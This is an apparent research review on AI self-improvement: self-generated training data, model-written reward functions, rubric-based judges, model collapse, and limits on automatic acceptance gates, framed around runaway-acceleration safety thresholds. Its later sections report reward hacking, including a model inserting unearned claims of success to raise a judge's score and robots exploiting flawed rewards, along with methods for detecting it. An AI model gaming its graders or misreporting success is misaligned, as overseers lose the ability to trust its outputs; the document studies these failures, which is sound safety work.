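The information available in the meantime was confusing. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public report in August described a significant AI-driven speed-up in its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". An unpublished version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Anthropic then said in documents for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.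 Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it.

Anthropic's wording allows for earlier action, since the threshold applies if the company either observes or expects a doubled rate of progress. The natural basis for that expectation is what the models can do and how much of the work they are doing. Tests of ability are therefore still needed, although they would have to cover narrow skills as well as research as a whole. METR recommended that Anthropic also track quantities such as algorithmic efficiency and spending on the inputs to research, which might give earlier signs of acceleration.

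Pace also reflects a company's staff and computers, not just its model. A safety case based on inability is supposed to hold even for a model running on unmonitored servers. If a company's progress hasn't sped up, its model may be harmless, or the company may not have used it much yet. Measuring pace is therefore a useful check on the inability argument but can't replace it.

### Where the positions part

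The weak claim could be true even if several narrow routes led nowhere, because people can step in where a model falls short. The strong claim needs at least one route, or a combination of them, to keep going without that help. Six questions separate these claims from each other and from the argument that a model without research ability can't run away:

- *Can data that a model made itself teach it anything new?* If the data only repeats what the model already knows, recursive learning should stop early. It could go further if some check picks out the rare attempts that succeed, since the model did not know in advance which ones they would be.
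- *Can models supply their own graders and tasks?* A process that relies on tests written by people can improve a model only at what those tests measure. A model that writes the tests could remove this limit, but it could also end up training its successor to satisfy a faulty grader.
- *Do the gains pass to successors?* A scaffold that makes up for one model's weaknesses may be useless to the next model. A student trained on a teacher's answers may pick up the teacher's abilities, its mistakes or both, and it is a further question whether the student can surpass the teacher.
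- *How much skill do the routes need?* If building a good training environment takes the same judgement as doing research, a model that fails tests of research ability will probably fail at this too, and the inability argument survives. If search and quick feedback can replace judgement, the tests are looking at the wrong skill.
- *Do the gains compound?* Anthropic expects them to, while Lambert expects friction to keep progress closer to linear. A large one-off speed-up would be enough for the weak claim. The strong claim requires each round of improvement to make the next one faster or larger.
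- *Would the tests now in use notice?* A test of general research ability could miss a model that is superb at one narrow job, and a measure of pace could pick up the consequences only after several months of faster progress.

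## Models that generate their own training data

Recursive learning, the path to runaway improvement that Clymer, Duan and colleagues described, depends on a model learning from data it wrote itself. Researchers have had versions of this working since 2022, almost always by checking the data before the model trains on it.

### The basic loop

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, set out the loop that much later work builds on. They wanted a model to reason step by step before answering. They had plenty of questions with known answers, but hardly any examples of written-out reasoning. Their method was:

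1. Show the model about ten questions with worked reasoning, then have it reason through every question in the training set.
2. Keep the attempts whose final answer matches the answer key, and discard the rest.
3. Train the original model on the kept attempts.
4. Go back to step 1 with the newly trained model, and stop when the scores stop rising.

The model was GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday life, its accuracy rose from 36.6% to 72.5%. A model about 30 times larger, trained to give the answers directly, scored 73.0%. On grade-school word problems, GPT-J's accuracy rose only from 3.1% to 10.7% after dozens of rounds.

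The model learns nothing from problems it never solves, so it stops improving once it stops solving new ones. Zelikman and colleagues partly got around this with hints. For example, if the model wrongly answered a question about where people put their grapes just before checking out, they told it that the answer was the grocery cart, asked for reasoning that led there, and deleted the hint from the training example. The hints raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 68.8% to 72.5%. The model also needs some ability to begin with. GPT-2, an older and weaker model, could not get the loop started even on addition.

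### What the filter contributes

Suppose a share p of a model's answers is right. A filter passes right answers at rate t and wrong ones at rate f. Of all the answers, a share pt is right and kept, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong and kept. The share of the kept data that is right is therefore

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a model answers correctly 20% of the time (p = 0.2), and the filter keeps 90% of right answers (t = 0.9) and 10% of wrong ones (f = 0.1). The share of kept answers that are right is then 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or 0.69, and 74% of the model's answers are discarded. The data improves because the filter keeps right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. If it kept both at the same rate, the share would stay at 0.2, whatever that rate was.

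Filtering multiplies the odds that an answer is right by t/f. In this example, the odds start at 1 to 4 and t/f is 9, so the odds for the kept data are 9 to 4.

STaR needs sound reasoning but checks only the final answer, so it keeps more bad reasoning when the answer is easy to guess. On a five-option question, bad reasoning that ends in a random choice passes one time in five. If a fifth of the reasoning is sound and always passes, 56% of the kept reasoning is sound. With the same starting share, the figure is 33% for a yes-or-no question and 96% for a question with a numerical answer that bad reasoning hits only one time in a hundred. Zelikman and colleagues warn that yes-or-no questions let through a lot of poor reasoning. They also tried making the model's attempts more random to get more variety, but this produced worse models because more attempts reached the right answer for the wrong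 reasons.

The formula assumes that the filter's mistakes are random. If they were, and training passed the full 69% on to the model, a second round with the same filter would give 95% and a third over 99%. But a real filter tends to make the same mistakes every time, so wrong answers that survive the first round usually survive later rounds too. Once most of the model's remaining errors are of this kind, t/f approaches 1 and the gains stop.

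The same arithmetic applies when a model selects text that people wrote, with p as the share of useful pages. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes a project called DCLM that used a model to filter web pages for pretraining. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the selected pages reached 64% on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, with 40% less computing than the previous best approach.

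### Models that set their own problems

STaR still needed people to supply the questions and the answer key. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, did without both by choosing a domain in which a computer can work out the answers. A single model proposes short Python programs together with inputs for them, and the computer runs each program to get the output. The model then has to fill in a missing piece:

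- **Deduction:** given the program and the input, predict the output.
- **Abduction:** given the program and the output, find an input that produces it.
- **Induction:** given some inputs and outputs, write a program that also works on examples it hasn't seen.

Running the code produces the answer to each task the model writes, so the model doesn't have to supply it. The system accepts a task only if its program runs without errors, avoids certain risky software packages and gives the same output when run twice.

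If a model that sets its own tasks were rewarded only for solving them, training would push it toward setting easy ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore reward the proposing role according to difficulty. The proposer gets no reward for a task that the model always or never solves, because the model would learn nothing from it. For any other task, the reward is one minus the success rate, so a task that the model solves one time in eight gives a reward of 0.875.

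The version with 7 billion parameters started from a model specialised in code. Its average score on standard tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The final score was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model trained on problems that people had collected. Most of the gain was in mathematics, where the average rose from 23.9 to 39.1 although the model had practised only on code. Larger models gained more, with increases of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. On tasks like those in training, the smallest model levelled off, while the two larger ones were still improving after 200 training steps.

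"Zero data" is a little misleading. The starting model had already been trained on a huge amount of human-written code and mathematics, and Zhao and colleagues chose the three kinds of task, the rewards and the programming language. But nobody wrote any of the problems, apart from one trivial program that returns its input, and the researchers say the loop can start without it.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, went further and removed the interpreter. They made two copies of the same model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them. The Solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the answer key. If p̂ is the share of answers that agree with it, the Challenger's reward, before a penalty for repetitive questions, is

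1 − 2|p̂ − ½|

This is highest when half the answers agree. The Solver then trains only on questions where three to seven of its ten answers matched the majority.

Larger models improved for more rounds, but all of them eventually got worse. The 4-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score rose from 42.6 to 49.1 over three rounds, then fell to 46.5 in the fourth. The 1.7-billion-parameter model peaked after two rounds, and the 0.6-billion-parameter model after one.

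Errors in the answer key seem to be a large part of the problem. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o to mark a sample of 200 questions from each round and found that the majority answer was right 79% of the time in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. The Challenger was finding questions that the Solver was unsure about, as intended, and a majority vote is least reliable on those questions.

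The gap between the Solver's accuracy in a single try and that of its majority vote gives a rough idea of how much it could still learn from its own votes. On the first round's questions, the untrained model was right 48% of the time in a single try, 31 points below its majority vote. On the third round's questions, the Solver that cast the votes was right 45% of the time, 18 points below the vote. The vote was still more accurate than a single try, but by a smaller margin, and it produced many more wrong labels.

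### Models that write their own study notes

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) uses a loop like those above to teach a model facts instead of skills. The system, SEAL, gives a model a passage and has it write notes, mostly a list of the passage's implications. The model trains on the notes and then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. It then trains to write more notes like the ones that led to better answers.

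Training on the passage alone only raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the questions from 32.7% to 33.5%. With notes it wrote before practicing note-writing, it got 39.7%. After two rounds of practice it got 47.0%, slightly more than the 46.3% it reached with notes by the much stronger GPT-4.1, so the best notes for a model to learn from don't have to come from a more capable one.

SEAL is also unusual because it trains the model to get better at improving itself. The improver therefore changes each round, as recursive improvement requires. But returns diminished quickly, probably because the model soon settled on breaking passages into simple facts, which left little more to discover about note-taking.

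Two other problems could limit how long SEAL can run. As the model learned passage after passage, its recall of the earlier ones gradually declined. The check is also slow, because testing one set of notes means training and examining a model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. Two rounds with 50 passages and five sets of notes for each would take four to six hours if the trials ran one after another. That is practical for a small model and a short passage, but it would be much less so if each trial were a large training run.

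People also supplied the passages, questions and answers, and chose the format of the notes. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) describes a variant in which the model also designs the format. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a model could write its own questions while the passage is still in its context. People would then not need to supply questions, but the check would be only as good as the questions the model wrote.

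### Successors that keep the check up to date

If loops stall because the model outgrows its check, one remedy is improving the check along with the model. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) adds a third player to the Challenger and Solver, a Judge that scores answers. The Judge also lets the loop work on writing and advice, which have no answer key.

Chu and colleagues train the Judge by giving it pairs of answers and telling it which is better based on how each was produced, because training it on its own scores would only reinforce its biases. In some pairs, the Solver's answer counts as better than the Challenger's, because only the Solver has practised answering. In others, the Solver does the same task twice, once in a single go and once in parts, with the Challenger splitting up the task and combining the results. The answer produced in parts counts as better.

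These assumptions are plausible but not always true, and the two sets of labels were useful at different stages. When Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers, it preferred the Solver's to the Challenger's in 88% of pairs at the start and about 66% later. It preferred the assembled answer in only 21% of pairs in the first round, when the Solver was too weak to benefit from the method, but in more than half from the fourth round and eventually in 70–80%.

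The 4-billion-parameter model improved through all ten rounds that Chu and colleagues ran, gaining 9.5 points on tests with checkable answers and 11.2 on tests without them. In the same comparison, R-Zero and a related method, G-Zero, peaked after two rounds. A version of J-Zero whose Judge never changed kept pace with the full version for about three rounds and then levelled off, as one would expect if the Solver had learned every distinction this Judge could make.

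| System and model size | Check | Gain | When the gains stopped | What people still supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR, 6B | Answer key | 36.6% to 72.5% on common sense, 3.1% to 10.7% on word problems | When the model solved no new problems | Questions, answers and about ten worked examples |
| Absolute Zero, 3B to 14B | Running the program | 5.7 to 13.2 points | 3B levelled off; 7B and 14B were still rising after 200 steps | Kinds of task, rewards and an interpreter |
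| R-Zero, 4B | Majority vote | 6.5 points in mathematics | After three rounds | The subject, rewards and filtering rules |
| SEAL, 7B | Questions about each passage | 33.5% to 47.0% | Slowed after two rounds | Passages, questions, answers and a format for notes |
| J-Zero, 4B | A Judge that keeps training | 9.5 and 11.2 points | Not within ten rounds | A ready-made Judge and the rules for training it |

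J-Zero relied on people in two ways. Its Judge began as an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model, which could already judge answers well. Chu and colleagues also decided when to stop each method by watching its scores on outside benchmarks, then reported the best version. A loop running without people would lack that signal unless it had reliable tests of its own, and R-Zero's fourth round shows the harm that continuing for too long could do.

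Other researchers deliberately bring in outside data. The search agents in *Dr. Zero* (2026) set themselves questions they can answer with a search engine, so the questions are based on real documents. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes a version of R-Zero in which a few human examples guide the Challenger.

All of these experiments used small models, with at most 14 billion parameters. In both Absolute Zero and R-Zero, the larger models did better or lasted longer, so the largest models may be less limited than these results suggest. Extrapolating far would be rash, though. Leading companies publish little about their own loops, and Chen and colleagues point out that outsiders see least of the most advanced work.

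### Whether the loop teaches anything new

A model without an answer key can improve itself only if it is better at recognising good answers than at producing them. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies this difference, the generation-verification gap, which is roughly how much more accurate a model's answers become when the model filters them by its own judgement. In the worked example above, the gap would be 0.69 − 0.20 = 0.49.

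Real gaps can be much smaller, and size alone doesn't appear to guarantee a useful check. Song and colleagues report relative gaps for the Qwen-1.5 models on grade-school mathematics. When a model reasoned about each answer and then marked it right or wrong, the gap was about zero with 0.5 billion parameters, 4% with 7 billion and 3.4% with 72 billion. With a multiple-choice verdict, the gap was 7.5% for the 7-billion model but −6.1% for the 14-billion one, which means that filtering made the larger model's answers worse.

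The gap should also depend heavily on the subject. It can be wide for a puzzle such as sudoku. But checking whether a poet was born in 1788 requires the same fact as giving the poet's birth year, so self-checking should add little there. Recursive learning therefore looks more promising for mathematics and code than for facts about the world, unless the model can look them up.

Even where the gap is large, the model may only be getting better at using what it already has. Audrey Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this "sharpening". A model may give a good answer a low probability. Training it on the answers it rates highly makes those answers more likely, so it can produce in one try what it could previously find only by making many tries and comparing them. This saves a great deal of computing but adds no information.

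Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, provide evidence that reinforcement learning often works this way even with a reliable answer key. They gave models many tries at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any try succeeded. If a single try succeeds with probability q, then k independent tries succeed at least once with probability

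1 − (1 − q)^k

The trained models did better with one try. With enough tries, the original models often caught up and solved more of the problems.

Training can make a model more reliable on a single try while reducing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose the original model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and training raises one rate to 70% and lowers the other to zero. The average success rate on a single try rises from 2% to 35%. But with 200 tries, the original model has a 98% chance of solving each problem, while the trained model can only ever solve one.

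The main reply to Yue and colleagues is that the training runs they studied were too short. In *ProRL*, Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. They found that the trained model could solve some problems that the original model failed no matter how many tries it had. The gains tended to be largest where the original model had been weakest. So the result of Yue and colleagues often holds, but not always.

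The two findings can be reconciled, because improving a small skill can make a large problem solvable. Suppose a problem takes 30 steps and the model gets each step right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a billion tries, which in practice is never. If practice on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model will solve the long problem about 4% of the time, even though it could already do each step some of the time. A 4% success rate is high enough for a filter to find correct solutions to train on.

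In STaR's experiments with addition, GPT-J at first added two-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time and longer ones hardly ever. Without hints, it generally had to master each length before it made progress on the next. With hints, it learned several lengths at once and reached 89.5% accuracy on sums of up to five digits after 16 rounds. In a later experiment it solved many sums with nine and ten digits, which it had never seen in training. Addition is a favourable case because the same small operation repeats. Chen and colleagues found a class of procedures that models can carry out but don't learn to reproduce from worked traces.

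Whether a loop adds information or only rearranges it may therefore matter less for safety than it first appears. A model that finds a good kernel or a working exploit once in ten tries is more dangerous than one that finds it once in a million, even if training added no new information in the strict sense. However, sharpening suggests that the loop stops helping when useful answers are so rare that the model never produces one for the filter to keep, and no easier problems lead up to them.

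### Model collapse and the need for outside information

A loop can also make a model worse. The best-known evidence is an article in *Nature* by Shumailov and colleagues (2024). As Chen and colleagues summarise it, models trained repeatedly on their own output undergo model collapse, in which they lose the rare things in the original data (the tails of the distribution) and eventually degenerate.

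A model trained on another model's output can lose rare information by chance alone. Suppose that one document in a thousand mentions a certain rare disease. A model that has learned this frequency perfectly and writes a thousand documents still has a 37% chance of never mentioning the disease. If that happens, a successor trained only on those documents will learn nothing about the disease, and neither will any model after it. These losses accumulate, because each round can remove more rare items and the lost ones can't return.

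The usual reply is that developers can keep the real data. If the original documents stay in the training set, each new model still trains on the ones that mention the disease. Chen and colleagues describe a theory in which mixing in real data, retrieving documents and rewarding variety all work by restoring some of the variety lost when a model trains on its own output. Collapse is therefore an engineering problem that a company with a large archive of human text can avoid, and presumably so could a model able to copy or download such an archive.

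Keeping the real data preserves what the model has learned, but improvement still requires a check on the generated data. A check can also narrow the data by favouring one kind of answer or question. R-Zero counters this by penalising the Challenger for near-duplicate questions. Without the penalty, the average mathematics score fell from 49.1 to 45.8, a loss of more than half the total gain.

Training can become unstable even when the check is reliable. Chen and colleagues cite experiments by Lin in which a model practised writing code for a verifiable pass-or-fail reward. Its success rate rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes to near zero, and standard methods for keeping a model close to its earlier version didn't prevent this. They also cite a study of self-play which found that collapse is the default unless the developer controls both what enters the training set and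 what ties the reward to reality. The filter formula doesn't account for this because it describes the data, not the effect of training on it.

Zenil argues for a more general limit. According to Chen and colleagues, he holds that if the share of a system's signal that comes from outside shrinks towards zero, the system must degenerate, with less variety and growing random error. This claim is about the long run and includes no number of rounds, so a loop could become much more capable before the limit took hold.

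The condition about outside signal matters even more, because the signal doesn't have to come from people. In Absolute Zero, the interpreter supplies a correct answer from outside the model for every task, and it can do so for any number of rounds. Running it takes almost no compute, and a model on an unmonitored server could use it just as easily. If Zenil is right, a model can't improve forever by consulting only itself, but it could still improve for a long time without people. The more serious restriction is that an interpreter can establish only what a program returns, not whether the program was worth writing or whether a drug will work.

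Nobody knows how much outside information a loop needs. In the Mirror Loop study, described by Chen and colleagues, models from three companies criticised and revised their own answers ten times. The amount that changed from one revision to the next fell by 55%, and the models were mostly rewording what they had. A single step of outside verification in the third round was enough to make the changes larger again. The study tested revision, not retraining, so it is only a hint that the amount needed may be small.

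## Models that write reward functions

A reward function can be a short program, but reinforcement learning may run it millions of times. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) points out that in Eureka-style methods, thousands of updates to the learner's weights follow each call to the model that writes the reward. The model writing the reward has to pick the quantities that matter, such as the distance between a robot's hand and a box, and weight them sensibly, but it doesn't have to know how to do the task.

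A model could therefore help produce abilities it lacks. Whether this takes research skill depends on how far trial runs can make up for poor judgement about which reward functions will work.

### Eureka

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, had GPT-4 write rewards for simulated robots. Their method was:

1. Give GPT-4 a description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that defines the robot's state and actions.
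2. Have it write 16 candidate reward functions.
3. Train a policy, the program that controls the robot, on each candidate, and score every policy on the task itself.
4. Show GPT-4 the best candidate, its score, and how each part of the reward changed during training.
5. Ask for 16 revised versions, and continue for five rounds in all.

The whole search ran five times per task, producing 400 candidate reward functions for each. The score in step 3 came with the benchmark and measures the result people want, such as whether a robot hand has turned an object to the right angle. An untrained policy almost never does this by chance, so it learns little from the score alone. The reward function gives it partial credit for progress.

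The benchmark had 29 tasks and 10 kinds of robot. On 24 of the tasks (83%), GPT-4's rewards matched or beat those written by the researchers who had designed the tasks, even though the training settings had been tuned to suit the human rewards. The average normalised improvement was 52%. But people may not be very good at writing rewards. In a survey that Ma and colleagues cite, 89% of reinforcement learning practitioners called their own rewards sub-optimal.

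The system also trained a simulated hand to spin a pen rapidly, which hand-written rewards had not achieved. The hand first learned to turn the pen to random positions and then practised the full spin with the same reward.

Much of the success came from trying many reward programs. If three quarters of a model's programs crash, the chance that all 16 in a round crash is 0.75¹⁶, or about 1%, so even a model that often writes broken code will usually produce at least one program that runs. Feedback also mattered, since two rounds of 16 gave better results than 32 first attempts. When GPT-4 saw only the task score and not the parts of the reward, the average normalised score on the nine simpler tasks fell by 28.6%. The weaker GPT-3.5 did worse than GPT-4 but still matched or beat the human-written rewards on most of those nine tasks.

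One of the rewards that Ma and colleagues print shows how little understanding the search may need. It combines three terms:

0.5 × (correct rotation) + 0.3 × (fingers close to the object) − 0.2 × (spin penalty)

The penalty seems intended to stop the object spinning too fast. It is zero up to a speed of 0.5, and above that it equals e^(−5(speed − 0.5)). It is almost 1 just above the threshold but less than 0.01 at a speed of 1.5, so it shrinks as the object spins faster, which is presumably a mistake. The search selects rewards based on how well the policies trained with them perform, so a flawed term can remain if it does no harm.

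People still supplied the simulator, the training algorithm and, most importantly, the task score, which Eureka needed to distinguish good reward functions from bad ones.

### Eureka's successors

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used people to check the generated rewards. After each training run, a user watched a video of the robot and described what was wrong, without seeing any code. On a cube-stacking task, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to almost 100%. Even without comments, the generated rewards did about as well as or better than expert-written ones on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks.

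A policy can also exploit faults in the simulator used to check it. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tested policies on a real four-legged robot that was supposed to walk at 2 metres per second, and the policy from plain Eureka didn't walk at all. In simulation, a policy can often score higher by straining the motors or moving unnaturally, so the search favours reward functions that don't account for safety.

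Ma and colleagues fixed this by asking GPT-4 to include terms for stability and smoothness, and then to choose how to vary friction, gravity and other physical settings during training. The robot walked at 1.21 metres per second with the new reward alone and averaged 1.66 when the physics was varied as well, compared with 1.32 for the human design. Most of the improvement therefore came from giving GPT-4 a better instruction, which a person had to realise was needed.

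Later methods added more elaborate searches, but these have mostly not improved results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, compares six published methods with equal training budgets. REvolve did best overall, and the other five performed too similarly to rank. Of 30 design choices tested separately, only four clearly helped, all of them simple, such as summarising the feedback.

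Extra rounds also brought diminishing returns. Most of the rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjusted the weights. The improvements are repeated gains, in the sense used earlier, because the model that writes the rewards is no better at it in the fifth round than in the first.

The researchers did improve the design procedure itself. They tried 24 variations on four tasks, kept what helped, and arrived at the two best methods in the comparison. One of these doesn't use the benchmark score and relies instead on a model that takes images of the robot as input, yet it beat every earlier method except REvolve. The search was small and partly manual. A model could presumably run a larger one, though each trial requires dozens of training runs.

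### A reward that looks right

Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *RDA*, describe a humanoid robot that has to walk up to a package, place both hands on it and push it gently to a target. An obvious reward would give some credit for hand contact and more for moving the package:

0.3 × contact + 0.7 × progress

Suppose that a robot pushing properly scores 1.0 for contact but moves slowly, so it scores 0.6 for progress. A robot that leans its chest on the package touches it weakly with one hand. It scores 0.25 for contact, as the average of 0.5 and 0, but 1.0 for progress. The totals are:

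- Pushing with both hands: 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72
- Leaning: 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 1.0 = 0.775

Training will therefore favour leaning. The weights and scores here are invented, but Lee and colleagues saw a robot learn this behaviour. The task score can't reveal the problem, because the package reaches the target either way.

As a separate measure, Lee and colleagues had GPT-4.1 watch videos of the finished policies and rate how well they followed the instructions. The robot soon completed the task every time, but its rating was only 0.30 out of 1. Eureka's policies on this task, some of which threw the package, got 0.28.

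During the search, the system also had another model, GPT-5, review videos and explain what had gone wrong. It detected the weak hand contact and multiplied both terms of the reward by the smaller of the two hands' contact scores. In the example, the leaning robot's smaller score is zero, so its total falls from 0.775 to zero, while the proper push still earns 0.72. Over several rounds of revisions, the rating rose to 0.68.

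This works only if the second measure can detect the fault. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, one policy scored well on a task in which a robot scratches a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, which is enough to cause severe pain but hard to see on video. Two of the researchers also judged from videos whether the robot had done the task. Their judgements correlated well with the benchmark on simple tabletop tasks (0.78) but poorly on humanoid ones (0.26). The benchmark was sometimes wrong. All nine learned humanoid policies that scored above 75% moved unnaturally, and a scripted robot could score about as well by hopping backwards.

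### From robots to language models

For a language model, the reward often has to score a piece of writing or a long series of actions. Developers first automated this by having models judge answers. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) credits Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022, with demonstrating that models can evaluate outputs against written principles. People wrote the principles, and the model's judgements replaced many of the human ratings. In 2024, researchers at Meta went further with self-rewarding language models, in which a single model wrote answers, graded them and trained on its own preferences.

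Many recent systems use a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge marks one by one. A model can write the rubric too. In *RubricArmor* (2026), models wrote rubrics for 2,000 user queries, and three small models then trained on the resulting scores. All three improved on a general test of answer quality with every rubric-writing method tested.

The judge may also be a generative reward model, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The judge in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) can run short programs to check an answer. It has 4 billion parameters, fewer than the 7 billion in the model it trains.

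These systems rarely search for a reward the way Eureka does. Eureka can train a policy on each of 400 candidate rewards because simulated robots take little compute to train. A similar search for a large language model would take hundreds of reinforcement learning runs, so the rubric usually has to be good enough without a search.

Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *DRACO*, revise the rubric during a single run instead. They trained a 27-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, a set of simulated apps in which an agent carries out errands over dozens of steps. For each task, the judge looks at six attempts and lists criteria based on the instructions and on what went wrong. It drops any criterion that all six attempts meet, because it can't distinguish them. If an attempt passes p of the remaining criteria that apply to it and fails f, its reward is

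(p − f) / (p + f)

An attempt that passes six and fails two gets 0.5. The judge also identifies the steps responsible for each verdict, so training can reinforce the good steps more than the rest.

| Reward used in training | AppWorld tasks completed | AppWorld tasks with unfamiliar apps | Banking tasks, not trained on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 69.4% | 49.7% | 15.8% |
| The benchmark's own pass-or-fail tests | 80.0% | 59.9% | 17.6% |
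| Rubrics, with the model as its own judge | 81.1% | 61.0% | 21.1% |
| Rubrics, with GPT-5.4 as judge | 85.3% | 61.5% | 20.4% |

Rubrics written by a model worked better as rewards than the correct answers did, probably because they carry more information. A failed test shows only that the attempt failed, while a rubric can also show what the attempt did right and which step made it fail.

### Whether a student can pass its judge

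The third row of the table suggests that a student can get better than its judge, so a model might not need a stronger model to train its successor. The model completed 69.4% of the tasks before training and 81.1% after learning from its own judgements. Some other results were weaker. On the tasks with unfamiliar apps, the self-judged model succeeded in all three tries 36.9% of the time, compared with 40.4% for the model trained on the benchmark's tests.

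A judge only has to rank attempts, so it can be useful even if it can't do the task itself. It benefits from the gap between checking and producing discussed in the last section, and developers can widen that gap by giving the judge extra information. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), the judge sees a source passage that the student doesn't.

The judge that seems best doesn't always train the best student, either. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge built on a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained a better student than a larger judge did. Some of the larger judges gave nearly every attempt the same high marks, which leaves the student with little to learn from.

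### When the student learns to please the judge

A judge's mistakes matter most when the student can discover and exploit them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

A bias that adds two points to every answer is harmless when training compares each answer with the average. But suppose the judge adds two points only to answers that include a claim of success. An answer of quality 7 without the claim scores 7, and an answer of quality 6 with it scores 8. The average of the two scores is 7.5, so training makes claims of success more likely and the better answer less likely.

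*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports on a model that was learning to predict what a computer system would return after an action. The model began to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised its scores without making its predictions more accurate. The developers then stopped giving credit for self-praise in the parts of a prediction that have a fixed right answer.

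The training score rises whether the student is improving or exploiting the training judge's flaws, so a developer needs a second judge to tell the difference. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes grading the student every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. If one judge is just harsher, the gap between their scores stays constant. If the training judge's scores rise while the other's fall, the student is learning to exploit the training judge. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports gains that held up in a similar check by two outside judges that never saw the rubric.

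Even when the judge applies the rubric perfectly, a student can meet every criterion while becoming long-winded or inaccurate in ways the rubric doesn't cover. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models scored higher on the rubric after training, but similar judges preferred the original models when comparing overall quality without the rubric. Using a stronger judge during training reduced the decline in medical answers from 2.26 points to 0.95.

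All of these problems can arise with a fixed judge, but such a judge can at least remain accurate as the student changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used answers from four other models to adjust a judge once, so that its stated confidence matched how often answers were right, then froze it and used it to train a new student. Across 25,600 of that student's answers, the judge's confidence was off by about 7 percentage points on average, roughly half the error of a more conventional judge. Its average reward never exceeded the student's true accuracy.

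There is less evidence on judges that change along with the student, and it is mixed. R-Zero's answer key became less accurate as each new Solver voted on it, although the questions were also getting harder. Training the Judge, however, kept J-Zero improving. The results may differ because J-Zero's Judge didn't learn from its own scores. If a judge does train on its own scores, it and the student can agree more and more while the answers get worse, and only a measure outside the training loop would show this.

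### What an automatic gate can guarantee

A closed loop needs a gate, a program that decides without human help whether to accept a proposed change. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no gate can accept every possible improvement and reject every possible change for the worse.

Their proof builds a candidate that defeats the gate. Suppose the current agent fails at some task. The new candidate runs the gate on itself and then does the opposite of what the gate expects:

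- If the gate accepts the candidate, it fails at the task, so the gate has accepted something that is no improvement.
- If the gate rejects the candidate, it succeeds, so the gate has rejected a real improvement.

A classical theorem guarantees that some programs can refer to their own code in this way. Letting the gate use randomness doesn't help. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the candidate harder to find, but the candidate still exists.

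This result concerns the worst case, and ordinary loops can easily avoid it. If there are finitely many candidates and each has a time limit, the gate can run them all and compare the scores. The trick of running the whole gate inside a candidate then fails, because the candidate would run out of time. Eureka's search is bounded in this way, and so are most of the loops described so far.

The guarantee then covers only the score that the gate measures. Moser and colleagues give an example with no trickery at all. Suppose an agent can solve ten tasks, but so slowly that it exceeds the time limit on every one. Its measured score is 0 and its true score is 10. Each update makes one task fast and breaks another:

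| Updates accepted | Solved in time | Solved slowly | Broken | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Every update meets the gate's criterion, yet the agent loses half of its ability. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss, much as the video ratings revealed that the robot was leaning.

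None of this proves that runaway self-improvement is impossible. A loop can tolerate some bad updates if the good ones outweigh them. The theorem also doesn't cover a gate that uses human input. A gate that accepts only updates with a mathematical proof of improvement never wrongly accepts an update, but it rejects infinitely many real improvements.

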